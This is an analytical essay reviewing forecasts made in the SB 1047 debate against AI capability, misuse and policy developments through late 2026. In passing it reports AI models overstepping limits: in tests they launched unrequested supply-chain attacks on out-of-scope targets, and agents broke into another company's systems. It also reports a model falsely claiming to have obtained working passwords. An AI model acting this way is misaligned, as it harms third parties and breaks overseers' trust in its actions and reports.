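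The two groups' views were closer than their headline estimates. Both thought it about 90 percent likely that AI would outperform people at nearly all economically important mental tasks by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within the next thousand years at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent. Several sceptics also considered their own estimates of extinction risk worryingly high. One wrote that "a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought governments should respond to a 1 percent chance of AI killing most of humanity in the same way as to a 25 percent chance.

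## Which forecasts have held up since?

By late November 2026, the forecast that AI models would soon gain dangerous abilities had held up well for hacking and less clearly for biological weapons. LeCun's expectation of slow progress had held up worse. The mass-casualty attacks that SB 1047 aimed to prevent had not happened, but two years is too short to learn much from that about the size of the risk.

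### The thresholds developers announced

Anthropic and OpenAI have policies that call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a set level of dangerous ability. They sometimes apply the safeguards early because they cannot yet rule out that a model has reached that level. Finding that it has is evidence that a forecast came true, but safeguards applied early show only that the company was worried.

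| Date | Announcement | Status |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 safeguards | Precaution |
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as "High" in biology and chemistry | Precaution |
| February 2026 | OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity | Precaution |
| August 2026 | OpenAI cannot rule out that Astra is "Critical" in cybersecurity | Precaution |
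| September 2026 | OpenAI rates Astra "Critical" in cybersecurity | Finding |
| October 2026 | OpenAI rates GPT-Rosalind-6 "High" in biology and chemistry | Rating based on test scores |

In every case the company that made the model also rated it, under rules it had written itself.

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the ASL-3 measures, which are meant to stop Opus 4 from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and to protect its weights from theft. Anthropic had "not yet determined" whether Opus 4 needed them, and said it might remove them if further tests showed that it did not. OpenAI was similarly cautious when it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that carries out tasks online, as "High" in biology. That rating means that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, and OpenAI said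 it had no definitive evidence that the agent could. It also described the February 2026 cybersecurity rating as a precaution.

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, which became its flagship model, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. It confirmed on September 1, in *Path to Astra* (2026), that the model had reached that level. "Critical" here describes an ability and is unrelated to the bill's "critical harm". A model is Critical if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal.

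In tests led by experts, Astra combined several unknown browser flaws into an attack that could run commands on a computer when its user opened a web page. It also found a way for an ordinary user to take full control of a hardened operating system. In 2024, GPT-4 had exploited only 7 percent of a small set of software flaws without descriptions of them.

Astra's perfect score on the ExploitBench test was weaker evidence, because OpenAI suspected that the test had leaked into the training data. OpenAI therefore built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra did much better on it than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had reported. OpenAI did not say whether the experts who led the other tests were outsiders. A company may gain publicity by calling its model dangerously capable, but OpenAI also delayed parts of Astra's development and restricted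 access to its hacking abilities, which makes the finding easier to believe.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, did some outside checking. In May 2026 it reported that AI models' results on its hacking tasks were running ahead of the trend since 2024. In September it reported on a pre-release version of Astra, tested with OpenAI's hacking filters switched off. In 29.2 percent of simulated runs, Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they get from someone else. Nobody had asked for the attack, and its targets were outside the assignment. GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*.

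OpenAI's own tests had suggested the opposite. When OpenAI gave both models very hard tasks and a chance to attack the surrounding systems instead, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to attack them in 56 percent of tests and Astra in none. The two sets of tests differed, so both results can be right. But anyone who had read only OpenAI's results would have expected Astra to stay within its assignment more reliably than Sol.

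The evidence on biology is less direct. GPT-Rosalind-6 uses the same weights as GPT-6 Astra but refuses fewer questions, and OpenAI offers it only to approved organisations. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), the model answered 78.3 percent of questions correctly on a test of hazardous biological knowledge, just below OpenAI's guideline of 80 percent for High. When OpenAI counted every refusal as a correct answer, since a refusal may hide knowledge, the score rose to 85 percent. With that adjustment, the model passed the guideline on three of four tests.

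SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, separately tested GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI later lowered the published score from 61.6 to 59.2 percent because Astra, unlike the models it was compared with, had been able to search the web. OpenAI also warned that its tests covered particular abilities and did not fully measure a model's capacity to cause biological harm. In November 2026 it published results from another outside group, Sequitur Research. The group asked GPT-6.2 Astra to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in a simulated laboratory (Turner, 2026, *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*).

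### Novices in a real laboratory

Computer tests cannot show whether a chatbot helps someone do laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial run between June and August 2025, around the time Anthropic and OpenAI were taking their first precautions. The trial gave 153 novices a series of laboratory tasks that together resembled building a virus from its genetic material. Half could use language models and the internet, and the rest had only the internet.

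Among those with language models, 5.2 percent completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of those without, a difference that was not statistically significant. The group with models did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly in growing cells, where 69 percent succeeded against 55 percent, but that difference fell just short of significance. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that a model made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

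So few people in either group finished the sequence that the trial could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a very large one. If mid-2025 models could have supplied everything a novice lacked, many more of the people using them should have finished.

SecureBio and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models and found that the models often gave wrong advice, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Our Picks*. A lack of hands-on skill was therefore not the only obstacle. This makes the trial less reassuring about later models, because developers can make a model's advice more accurate.

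No comparable trial of 2026 models appears to have been published. Anthropic nevertheless went further in its October 2026 filing to sell shares to the public. Sputnik's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Potentially Be Used to Create Weapons* (2026) quotes the filing as saying that the company's best models "have demonstrated" abilities that could give "meaningful assistance" to people seeking such weapons. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, so the quotation needs checking against the filing. Companies list every risk they can think of in such filings because investors may sue over an omission. But investors may also sue over a false statement, and "have demonstrated" describes something that has already happened.

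### Misuse on record

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers had used its programming tool, Claude Code, to spy on companies and government bodies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) called this the first reported case of its kind. According to SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), the tool did 80 to 90 percent of the work of breaking in, the hackers targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic had "high confidence" that a Chinese state group was responsible. Only a few attempts succeeded, and Claude sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. Outsiders had to rely largely on Anthropic for these details, since it held the records of what the hackers had typed.

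The evidence of biological misuse is weaker. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026). Research that could support a weapon is still far from producing one, and some of it also has peaceful uses.

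Reports of AI-assisted hacking have become much more common. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database, lists 5 attacks for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. It classifies AI's involvement as confirmed in 146 of the 289 cases. According to the published reports, AI did some of the attack work itself in none of the 2024 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases. The database includes only attacks that people noticed and reported, so part of the increase may come from security firms looking harder for AI.

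In October 2026, one criminal operation used 44 AI agents to look for weaknesses in at least 19 organisations, according to NDTV's *Hackers Used 44 AI Agents To Automate Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. ITPro's *Cyber researchers issue warning over 'hybrid AI' ransomware capabilities* reports that the security firm Bitdefender concluded an AI agent had done the repetitive work in a ransomware attack on British schools. Bitdefender inferred this from the speed of the commands and from mistakes typical of a model working from memory.

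People still direct most of these attacks. The security company Orange Cyberdefense identified about 7,500 cases of online extortion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025. None of the incidents it analysed was fully automated by AI, according to Adevărul's *Vom vedea pierderi de vieți omenești*, which relayed a Financial Times analysis. Extortion had been growing quickly since 2020, before these tools were common, so AI cannot explain the whole increase.

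### Has any event met the bill's definition?

No publicly known event had clearly met SB 1047's definition of critical harm by late November 2026. A news search of reports since October 15 found no AI-caused event with mass casualties or $500 million of damage, but it returned only ten results, too few to support a firm "no". There is slightly more evidence on biology. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* found no public evidence that an AI agent had started a biological weapons project on its own or released a pathogen. That finding doesn't cover people who use a chatbot for help with such weapons, although an attack that killed large numbers of people would be hard to miss.

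Damage of $500 million could more easily go unrecognised, because victims may take months to add up their losses and investigators may never learn whether the attackers used AI. The closest candidate is an October 2026 attack on more than 700 businesses in France. It shut down cooling systems, spoiled food and started fires, according to ynet's *לא רק טילים וכטב"מים*, and investigators attributed it to Iran's Revolutionary Guards. The investigators found possible links between the hackers' tools and servers running Claude, but had not shown that Claude was used in the attack.

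Losses would have to average about $700,000 per business to reach $500 million. That is high for spoiled stock but possible where a building burned down. No reliable total was available. The incident would also have to count as an attack on critical infrastructure, and a covered model would have had to carry it out or give precise instructions for it.

A January 2026 attack on a Mexican water utility is a better-documented case of AI use against infrastructure, but it did less damage. The attackers used Claude to find the screens staff used to monitor the system, then failed to get into the controls, according to Yeni Şafak's *Study finds AI models plot infrastructure attacks in 90% of attempts*. In the study, by the security company Frenos, three leading commercial models produced workable plans against simulated water and power systems in about 90 percent of attempts. The models worked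 from information that Frenos supplied, and they sometimes left out essential steps or assumed access they did not have.

### What two quiet years can show

The two years since the veto, like the first two after ChatGPT's release, are consistent with a wide range of yearly probabilities. The last column of the table shows how many quiet years in a row would have less than a 5 percent chance of occurring, a common threshold for rejecting a hypothesis.

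| Yearly probability | Chance of two quiet years | Quiet years needed to reject it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 81% | 29 |
| 1% | 98% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2,995 |

Someone who at first thought estimates of 10 percent and 0.1 percent equally likely to be right would now give the higher one a 45 percent chance, down from 50. The record is weak evidence against high estimates and almost no evidence against low ones.

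The calculation also assumes that the danger stays the same, but models in 2026 can do things that models in 2024 could not, so quiet years with weaker models are poor evidence about stronger ones. Developers also had safeguards on their best models for most of this period, and nobody knows what people would have done with those models without the safeguards.

### LeCun and the difficulty of the next steps

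LeCun complained in September 2024 that the bill's supporters underestimated "how difficult the next steps in AI will be", according to VentureBeat. He gave no date or measure, so his forecast cannot be scored exactly, but by the usual measures progress sped up.

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many AI tests into one score. The best score rose from 125.8 in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, to 142.3 in December 2024, with o1, and 167 in September 2026, with GPT-6 Astra. It gained about 16 points in the first 21 months and 25 in the next 21. Epoch AI dates the acceleration to April 2024, five months before LeCun's post.

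METR measures progress by the length of task that a model can complete with a 50 percent success rate, based on the time a skilled person would need. *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, put the figure at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released five months after LeCun's post, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months after that. In March METR corrected a fault in its method, which lowered the figures for recent models by up to 20 percent. Even with the full reduction, Opus 4.5 could handle tasks more than four times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet could. METR later put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but it considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few long tasks.

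These measures have limits that slightly help LeCun's case. Test-makers choose tasks they can mark, and a model that succeeds half the time on a well-defined task may fail more often in real office work. LeCun may also have meant the steps towards human-level intelligence. In a Paris lecture in September 2026, he still called language models "very limited" and not a viable path to it, according to Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). On November 22, after Elon Musk said superintelligence had arrived, LeCun replied that no car could yet drive itself everywhere a person can, though most 17-year-olds learn to drive in about 20 hours. He called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence", according to NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026).

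LeCun has a point about driving and robots, but his argument about data now looks weaker. He used to say that a four-year-old's eyes had taken in about 50 times as much data as a language model's training text. In an interview that IT之家's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练 AI 永远无法达到人类水平智能* reported on November 30, he put the flow through the optic nerves at 2 megabytes a second, a tenth of his earlier figure, and the text at about 100 terabytes. At that rate, a child also takes in roughly 100 terabytes in 16,000 waking hours, so LeCun has to rely on his claim that sight teaches things that text cannot. Developers now also train their leading models on images, so his conclusion about text alone applies to them less directly.

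None of this affects the employees' warnings about misuse, since a model can find a flaw in a browser without knowing how to drive.

LeCun's charge that the employees overestimated their companies' lead has held up better. Four months after OpenAI first released o1, DeepSeek claimed to have matched it. If anything, this gives the bill's supporters more reason to worry about how fast dangerous abilities spread, but it also weakens the case for a law that reaches only a few expensive models.

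### The supporters' forecasts

Amodei had told the Senate that between July 2025 and July 2026, AI might be able to fill in all the missing steps in making a biological weapon. At the start of that period, the laboratory trial found no sign that it could do so for novices. By the end, OpenAI and Anthropic were more worried, but nobody had repeated the trial with newer models, so his forecast remains unresolved. He had also forecast a "substantial risk" in the absence of safeguards, and both companies added safeguards, so a year without an attack would not have refuted him. That is a fair way to describe a risk, but it makes the forecast very hard to prove wrong.

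Amodei singled out biology, and that emphasis was off. OpenAI's tests in September 2024 also seemed to make biology the nearer danger, since the company rated o1 medium for biology and low for cybersecurity. Two years later it found the higher level of ability in cybersecurity. Amodei also treated loss of control over AI systems as a long-term risk, yet OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems during tests three years after his testimony. The break-in was far smaller than the event he had in mind, but it came sooner than his timetable suggested.

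Anthropic wrote to Newsom that serious misuse was possible in one to three years. It detected the spying campaign 13 months later, in September 2025. If spying counts as serious misuse, the forecast came true early in that range. If Anthropic meant catastrophic misuse, the range runs until August 2027.

Bengio and colleagues made the riskiest prediction, that rejecting SB 1047 would look like a worse mistake "within a year", or by August 2025. More capable models had arrived by then, as they expected. But Anthropic and OpenAI had only taken precautions, and the espionage campaign was not yet public, so the deadline came before the evidence they needed. Their broader claim, that some catastrophic risks could emerge within years instead of decades, has not been tested, because most of the decade they meant is still to come.

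The AI company employees who wrote that models "may soon pose severe risks" gave no date, so their forecast is hard to fault. They were right to name cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. For biological weapons, the evidence so far supports their claim that severe risks are possible better than their claim that those risks could come soon.

### Would the bill have helped?

Even where a forecast of danger was correct, SB 1047 would have reduced that danger only by changing what developers did, and some were already doing much of what it required. Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards under its own policy. OpenAI delayed Astra, tested it and restricted access without being ordered to. According to a California State Senate press release on SB 53, Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to test their models for safety, so for them the bill would often have enforced existing promises.

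The recorded misuse was also mostly outside the bill's scope. The spying campaign harmed its victims but caused no mass casualties and no known damage near $500 million. The bill would have let Anthropic release the model if the company had taken reasonable care against the much larger harms the bill listed. It also would not have affected attackers who used models trained below its thresholds, including cheap open-weight ones.

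The bill could have made more difference to a developer that tested carelessly or broke its promises when a competitor got ahead, because a company can rewrite its own policy at any time but can't rewrite a law. The bill would also have left a better record. OpenAI would have had to keep its test results for Astra in enough detail for others to repeat the tests, and an auditor would have checked each year whether it had followed its own safety plan. Without the bill, the strongest evidence that the supporters' forecast on hacking came true is a company's account of its own model, partly checked by a government institute in another country.

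## What did the argument achieve, and where do the critics stand now?

Newsom's veto gave the opponents of SB 1047 the result they wanted, but he accepted only part of their case. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that the bill regulated the wrong thing and needed better evidence behind it, but he rejected the claim that there was nothing to regulate. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, a lighter law aimed at the same kind of developer.

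### What Newsom accepted and what he rejected

Newsom's main objection was that the bill ignored whether people used an AI system "in high-risk environments", for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He complained that it applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. A developer would have had to test a large model even if customers used it only to track parcels. But the developer would have tested the model, not each use of it, so the cost would not have grown with the number of basic functions.

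He also objected that the bill covered only the most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". Smaller, specialised models, he wrote, "may emerge as equally or even more dangerous". This forecast was speculative in the same sense the critics complained about, since nobody had seen the harm and he gave no date, probability or evidence for it.

The forecast is plausible, because a model trained only on biological data might need far less computing power than a general chatbot. DeepSeek's cheap R1 model gives the forecast some support. But the models that developers have rated most dangerous, such as Astra, are their leading general-purpose ones.

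Newsom said he would not settle for a solution that lacked "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He did not define the phrase, but analyzing a trajectory means projecting where something is heading, so he was asking for a forecast based on evidence. NetChoice and its allies had asked for more than a forecast when they objected that nobody had yet used AI to cause mass casualties. Newsom agreed with Wiener that the state "cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe". He disagreed with those who saw "no problem here to solve", and thought California might well have to act alone if Congress did nothing.

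His other decisions that day fit this view. According to the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (2024), he signed a law requiring the state's Office of Emergency Services to assess AI threats to critical infrastructure, including threats that could cause mass casualties. The office was already studying the energy system with AI companies, and he told it to examine water next and then communications. SB 1047 covered some of the same dangers.

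Newsom's letter had two weaknesses. He wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols, which was the bill's central requirement. Like most of the critics, he also did not say what finding would have changed his mind.

### How each side read the veto

"We won!" Ng (2024) wrote in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*. He thanked Li, LeCun, Marc Andreessen and others for their help, and repeated that the bill's basic mistake was to regulate technology instead of applications. He quoted Newsom's remarks about evidence but left out Newsom's refusal to wait for a catastrophe and his rebuke to people who saw no problem. Ng also called the outcome a victory for open source, which Newsom's letter had not mentioned. His claim that people had co-opted the term "AI safety" for speculative risks with little basis in science went well beyond anything Newsom had said.

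Ng wanted more money for research into AI risks and more transparency about models, and he recommended a plan by the Berkeley computer scientist Dawn Song and her collaborators. The bill's supporters wanted much the same, but they wanted the law to require transparency.

Wiener called the veto a setback that left developers with "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". That was an overstatement. His ally Hendrycks said the same day that the debate had made developers more aware that they "already have to exercise reasonable care" or risk being found liable. Wiener also saw a gain, since the fight had forced the large AI companies to be specific about the protections they could offer.

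Zvi Mowshowitz did not believe Newsom's explanation for the veto. Newsom had worried weeks earlier about the bill's "chilling effect", so it was odd for him to complain later that it left smaller models alone. Axios reported that Nancy Pelosi thanked him for helping "small entrepreneurs and academia", which also fit poorly with that complaint. Mowshowitz suspected that the real reasons were lobbying, concern for the industry or Newsom's presidential ambitions. He had no direct evidence, but his suspicion is a reasonable inference from Newsom's two complaints.

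Mowshowitz also thought Newsom's preferred approach would fail. He argued that once a capable model is public, people can use it for almost anything, and a government cannot enforce rules about its use against foreign hackers. He expected such rules to burden small companies more than SB 1047 would have, because every business that deployed AI would face a growing list of requirements. He cited the EU's AI Act as a warning, but the comparison is only partly fair because the Act also regulates models directly, with a computing threshold a tenth of SB 1047's.

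Mowshowitz proposed testing the critics' predictions against share prices. On September 17, the chance that Newsom would sign the bill fell from 46 to 20 percent on the betting site Polymarket. Technology shares barely moved then, or on the first trading day after the veto. Mowshowitz concluded that investors did not expect the bill to do much damage, because a sharp slowdown in AI would have hurt the chipmaker Nvidia.

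This is some evidence against the more extreme predictions, but the test is too weak to detect moderate harm. If the bill would have cut Nvidia's value by 1 percent, a 26-point fall in the bill's chances should have raised the share price by only about 0.26 percent, which is too little to distinguish from ordinary daily price changes. Share prices also don't measure effects on universities or unlisted start-ups.

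The critics had not won over the public. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, worked with Dean Ball, a policy analyst who opposed the bill, on a neutrally worded poll. In that poll, 62 percent supported SB 1047 and 25 percent opposed it. Mowshowitz conceded that most voters had not thought much about the subject.

### The evidence Newsom asked for

Newsom asked Li to lead the analysis with Jennifer Chayes, a dean at Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Their group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025, without arguing for or against any particular bill. The report's account of AI's abilities and risks relied heavily on an international scientific report led by Bengio, one of SB 1047's best-known supporters.

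Li and her colleagues thought a government could act on harms that had not yet happened. They wrote that "we do not need to observe a nuclear weapon explode" to know that it would cause extensive harm. This is a good answer to anyone who wants to see a disaster before regulating, but it does not fully answer Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint that AI has no tested theory on which to base predictions.

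The group found clear evidence of existing harm from scams, sexual images made without consent, biased systems and breaches of privacy. It found unclear but growing evidence for AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control. Some experts thought these last dangers were decades away, while others thought large-scale harm could come within months. These findings confirmed the critics' view that the evidence for the harms SB 1047 targeted was incomplete. But the group concluded that the state should require companies to produce more evidence, whereas many critics had treated the uncertainty as a reason to leave developers alone.

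Newsom had asked for an analysis of where AI was heading, and the group did not make dated forecasts of its own. It did describe what had changed since the veto:

- OpenAI's o3 had outscored 94 percent of expert virologists on a test.
- OpenAI had reported that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.
- Google had said its Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning level for helping with cyberattacks.

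The group wrote that the evidence on weapons and loss of control had grown since its March draft. Most of that evidence came from developers' own reports. The virology result was also based on answers to questions, and the laboratory trial that began the same month found no significant benefit to novices.

Li's group also discussed tobacco and oil companies, which had hidden what they knew about the harm their products did. ExxonMobil's researchers had predicted global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. Casper and colleagues had also compared AI companies to these industries, but Li's group said it was not suggesting that AI companies had the same motives. Some commenters on the draft still objected that AI companies were more open, since many published safety reports.

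### What the group recommended

The group mainly recommended that developers publish more about their safety and security practices and the tests they run before release. It cited a 2024 index that scored major developers on openness. They averaged 34 percent on training data, 31 percent on measures to reduce risk and 15 percent on their models' effects on society.

Disclosure alone would leave the public relying on companies' own accounts, so the group also proposed ways to check them. Outside researchers who test models in good faith would get legal protection, because companies' terms of service often forbid such research. Employees could report dangerous conduct even if it broke no law. Developers would have to report serious incidents, and users could do so voluntarily. The group suggested starting with a narrow definition of an incident, since too many trivial reports could hide the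 important ones.

The group was more sympathetic to the critics on thresholds. It advised legislators not to rely on training computation alone, because the figure quickly goes out of date and doesn't reflect how widely people use a model, though it could still serve as an easy first filter. The group thought test results and a model's effects on society were closer to what a law about danger should measure. But it found that few tests were trustworthy enough, and that developers of open models often cannot tell how many people use their models.

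The group also pointed out that a developer can estimate computation before training, but test results come only afterwards. This partly defends SB 1047, which needed an early measure because some of its duties began before training.

The table compares the group's findings with Li's Fortune article of August 2024.

| Subject | Li's article, 2024 | The group's report, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic misuse | Did not discuss weapons or cyberattacks | Unclear but growing evidence |
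| Computing threshold | "Arbitrary" | Flawed alone, possibly useful as a first filter |
| Open models | The bill would "devastate" the community | Good for innovation and science, but perhaps easier to misuse |
| Duties for developers | Opposed liability for other people's misuse | Disclosure, outside testing and incident reports; no new liability |

Li paid much more attention to catastrophic risk in 2025, but she did not clearly reverse her position. She had never objected to disclosure, and had written in 2024 that legislation was "critical" to governing AI well. She was one of more than twenty contributors to the report, so its wording may not match her views exactly. In February 2025, while the group was working on the report, she was still urging governments to base AI policy on science instead of science fiction.

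### SB 53

Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. Wiener wrote it, and two of SB 1047's sponsors, Economic Security California Action and Encode, also sponsored it, according to the California Legislature's analysis. *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a summary by the law firm Goodwin, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law.

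| Provision | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | More than 10^26 operations |
| Extra limit on the heaviest duties | None | Developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Size of catastrophe | Mass casualties or $500 million of damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage |
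| Published safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Duty of reasonable care | Yes | No |
| Ban on releasing models with unreasonable risk | Yes | No |
| Full shutdown | Yes | No |
| Yearly outside audit | Yes | No |
| Largest civil penalty | 10 percent of the cost of training computation, 30 percent for later violations | $1 million per violation |

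SB 53 therefore keeps most of what Casper and colleagues called process rules, though not the yearly audit, and drops the main limits on what developers may release. It also requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, a requirement SB 1047 did not have in this form.

Under the law, loss of control over a model counts as an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so OpenAI might not have had to report its agents' July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face under that clause. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

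Newsom's new law leaves out smaller models, the same fault he had found in SB 1047. It keeps the same computing threshold and adds one for revenue, although the working group had warned against measures of company size that ignored how the AI industry works. In its findings, the Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies might later pose significant catastrophic risk and require another law (ETO AGORA, *California SB 53*, 2025). Newsom could answer that disclosure is a modest requirement and less likely to give people false confidence. The state's technology department must also recommend updates every year, which partly meets his demand for adaptability (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*, 2025).

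SB 53 gives some support to Mowshowitz's doubts about the veto, because Newsom signed a narrower law than the one he had vetoed as too narrow. But Mowshowitz had feared that rules on uses would come next, and Ng had celebrated the veto as a defeat for regulating technology. SB 53 matched neither expectation, since it applies to developers of large models whatever people use them for. The critics' lasting success was getting liability, the release ban and the shutdown duty dropped.

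Li, Cuéllar and Chayes welcomed the law in a joint statement, saying it moved California towards the "trust but verify" principles in their report. Some technology companies opposed it and wanted federal legislation, according to Broadband Breakfast's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Landmark Bill Creating AI Safety Measures*. Anthropic supported it, calling its rules "practical safeguards" that many companies already followed. If so, the law requires little change from those companies and mainly makes it harder for them to stop.

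The working group had wanted outsiders to verify companies' claims, but SB 53 did little to provide that. In September 2026, California added two laws on auditing AI, SB 813 and AB 1405.

### Federal pre-emption and the critics' later positions

Since SB 1047, the critics' fight has moved partly to Washington. In May 2025, the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. The Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Ng wrote in his newsletter that month that he was disappointed. He thought lobbyists found it easiest to get bad rules passed while a technology was new and poorly understood, and that a pause would have given regulators time to learn the real risks.

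His point about timing is reasonable, and it is a version of his 2024 demand for evidence. But a pause produces evidence only if someone is required to collect it. A ten-year ban could have blocked laws like SB 53, which require companies to publish the information regulators would need.

Andreessen Horowitz also wanted Congress to set the rules for AI development. In August 2025, the firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started with more than $100 million and opposed a patchwork of state rules. When Newsom signed SB 53, the firm's head of government affairs, Collin McCune, gave the law some credit for considering start-ups, but objected that it regulated how companies develop AI and that states were taking the lead. The firm had made the same objection in its 2024 letter, but the praise was new, probably because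 of SB 53's revenue threshold.

The argument for a single national law has merit, because developers sell the same models in every state and the working group also wanted to avoid conflicting rules. Its weakness is that Congress had not passed a law to replace the state ones. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws, and the department later sided with xAI against Colorado. If a court strikes down a state law before Congress acts, developers will have neither the state rules nor federal ones to follow.

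In 2025, LeCun was as suspicious of warnings about misuse as he had been in 2024. That November, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude Code for spying, Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut called for urgent regulation. LeCun replied on X that people who wanted rules to suit themselves were manipulating Murphy and using dubious studies to scare the public into regulating open models out of existence.

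He had reason to be cautious, since Anthropic sells closed models. But he attacked the motives of the people giving the warning and offered no evidence that the hacking had not happened. Security firms with no models to protect have since reported many other attacks involving AI, which makes his explanation harder to defend.

Around the same time, LeCun was preparing to leave Meta to start his own AI company. His view of regulation did not change when he left, which weakens the suspicion that he opposed SB 1047 only because Meta published open models. As a founder, he still has a financial interest in how governments regulate AI.
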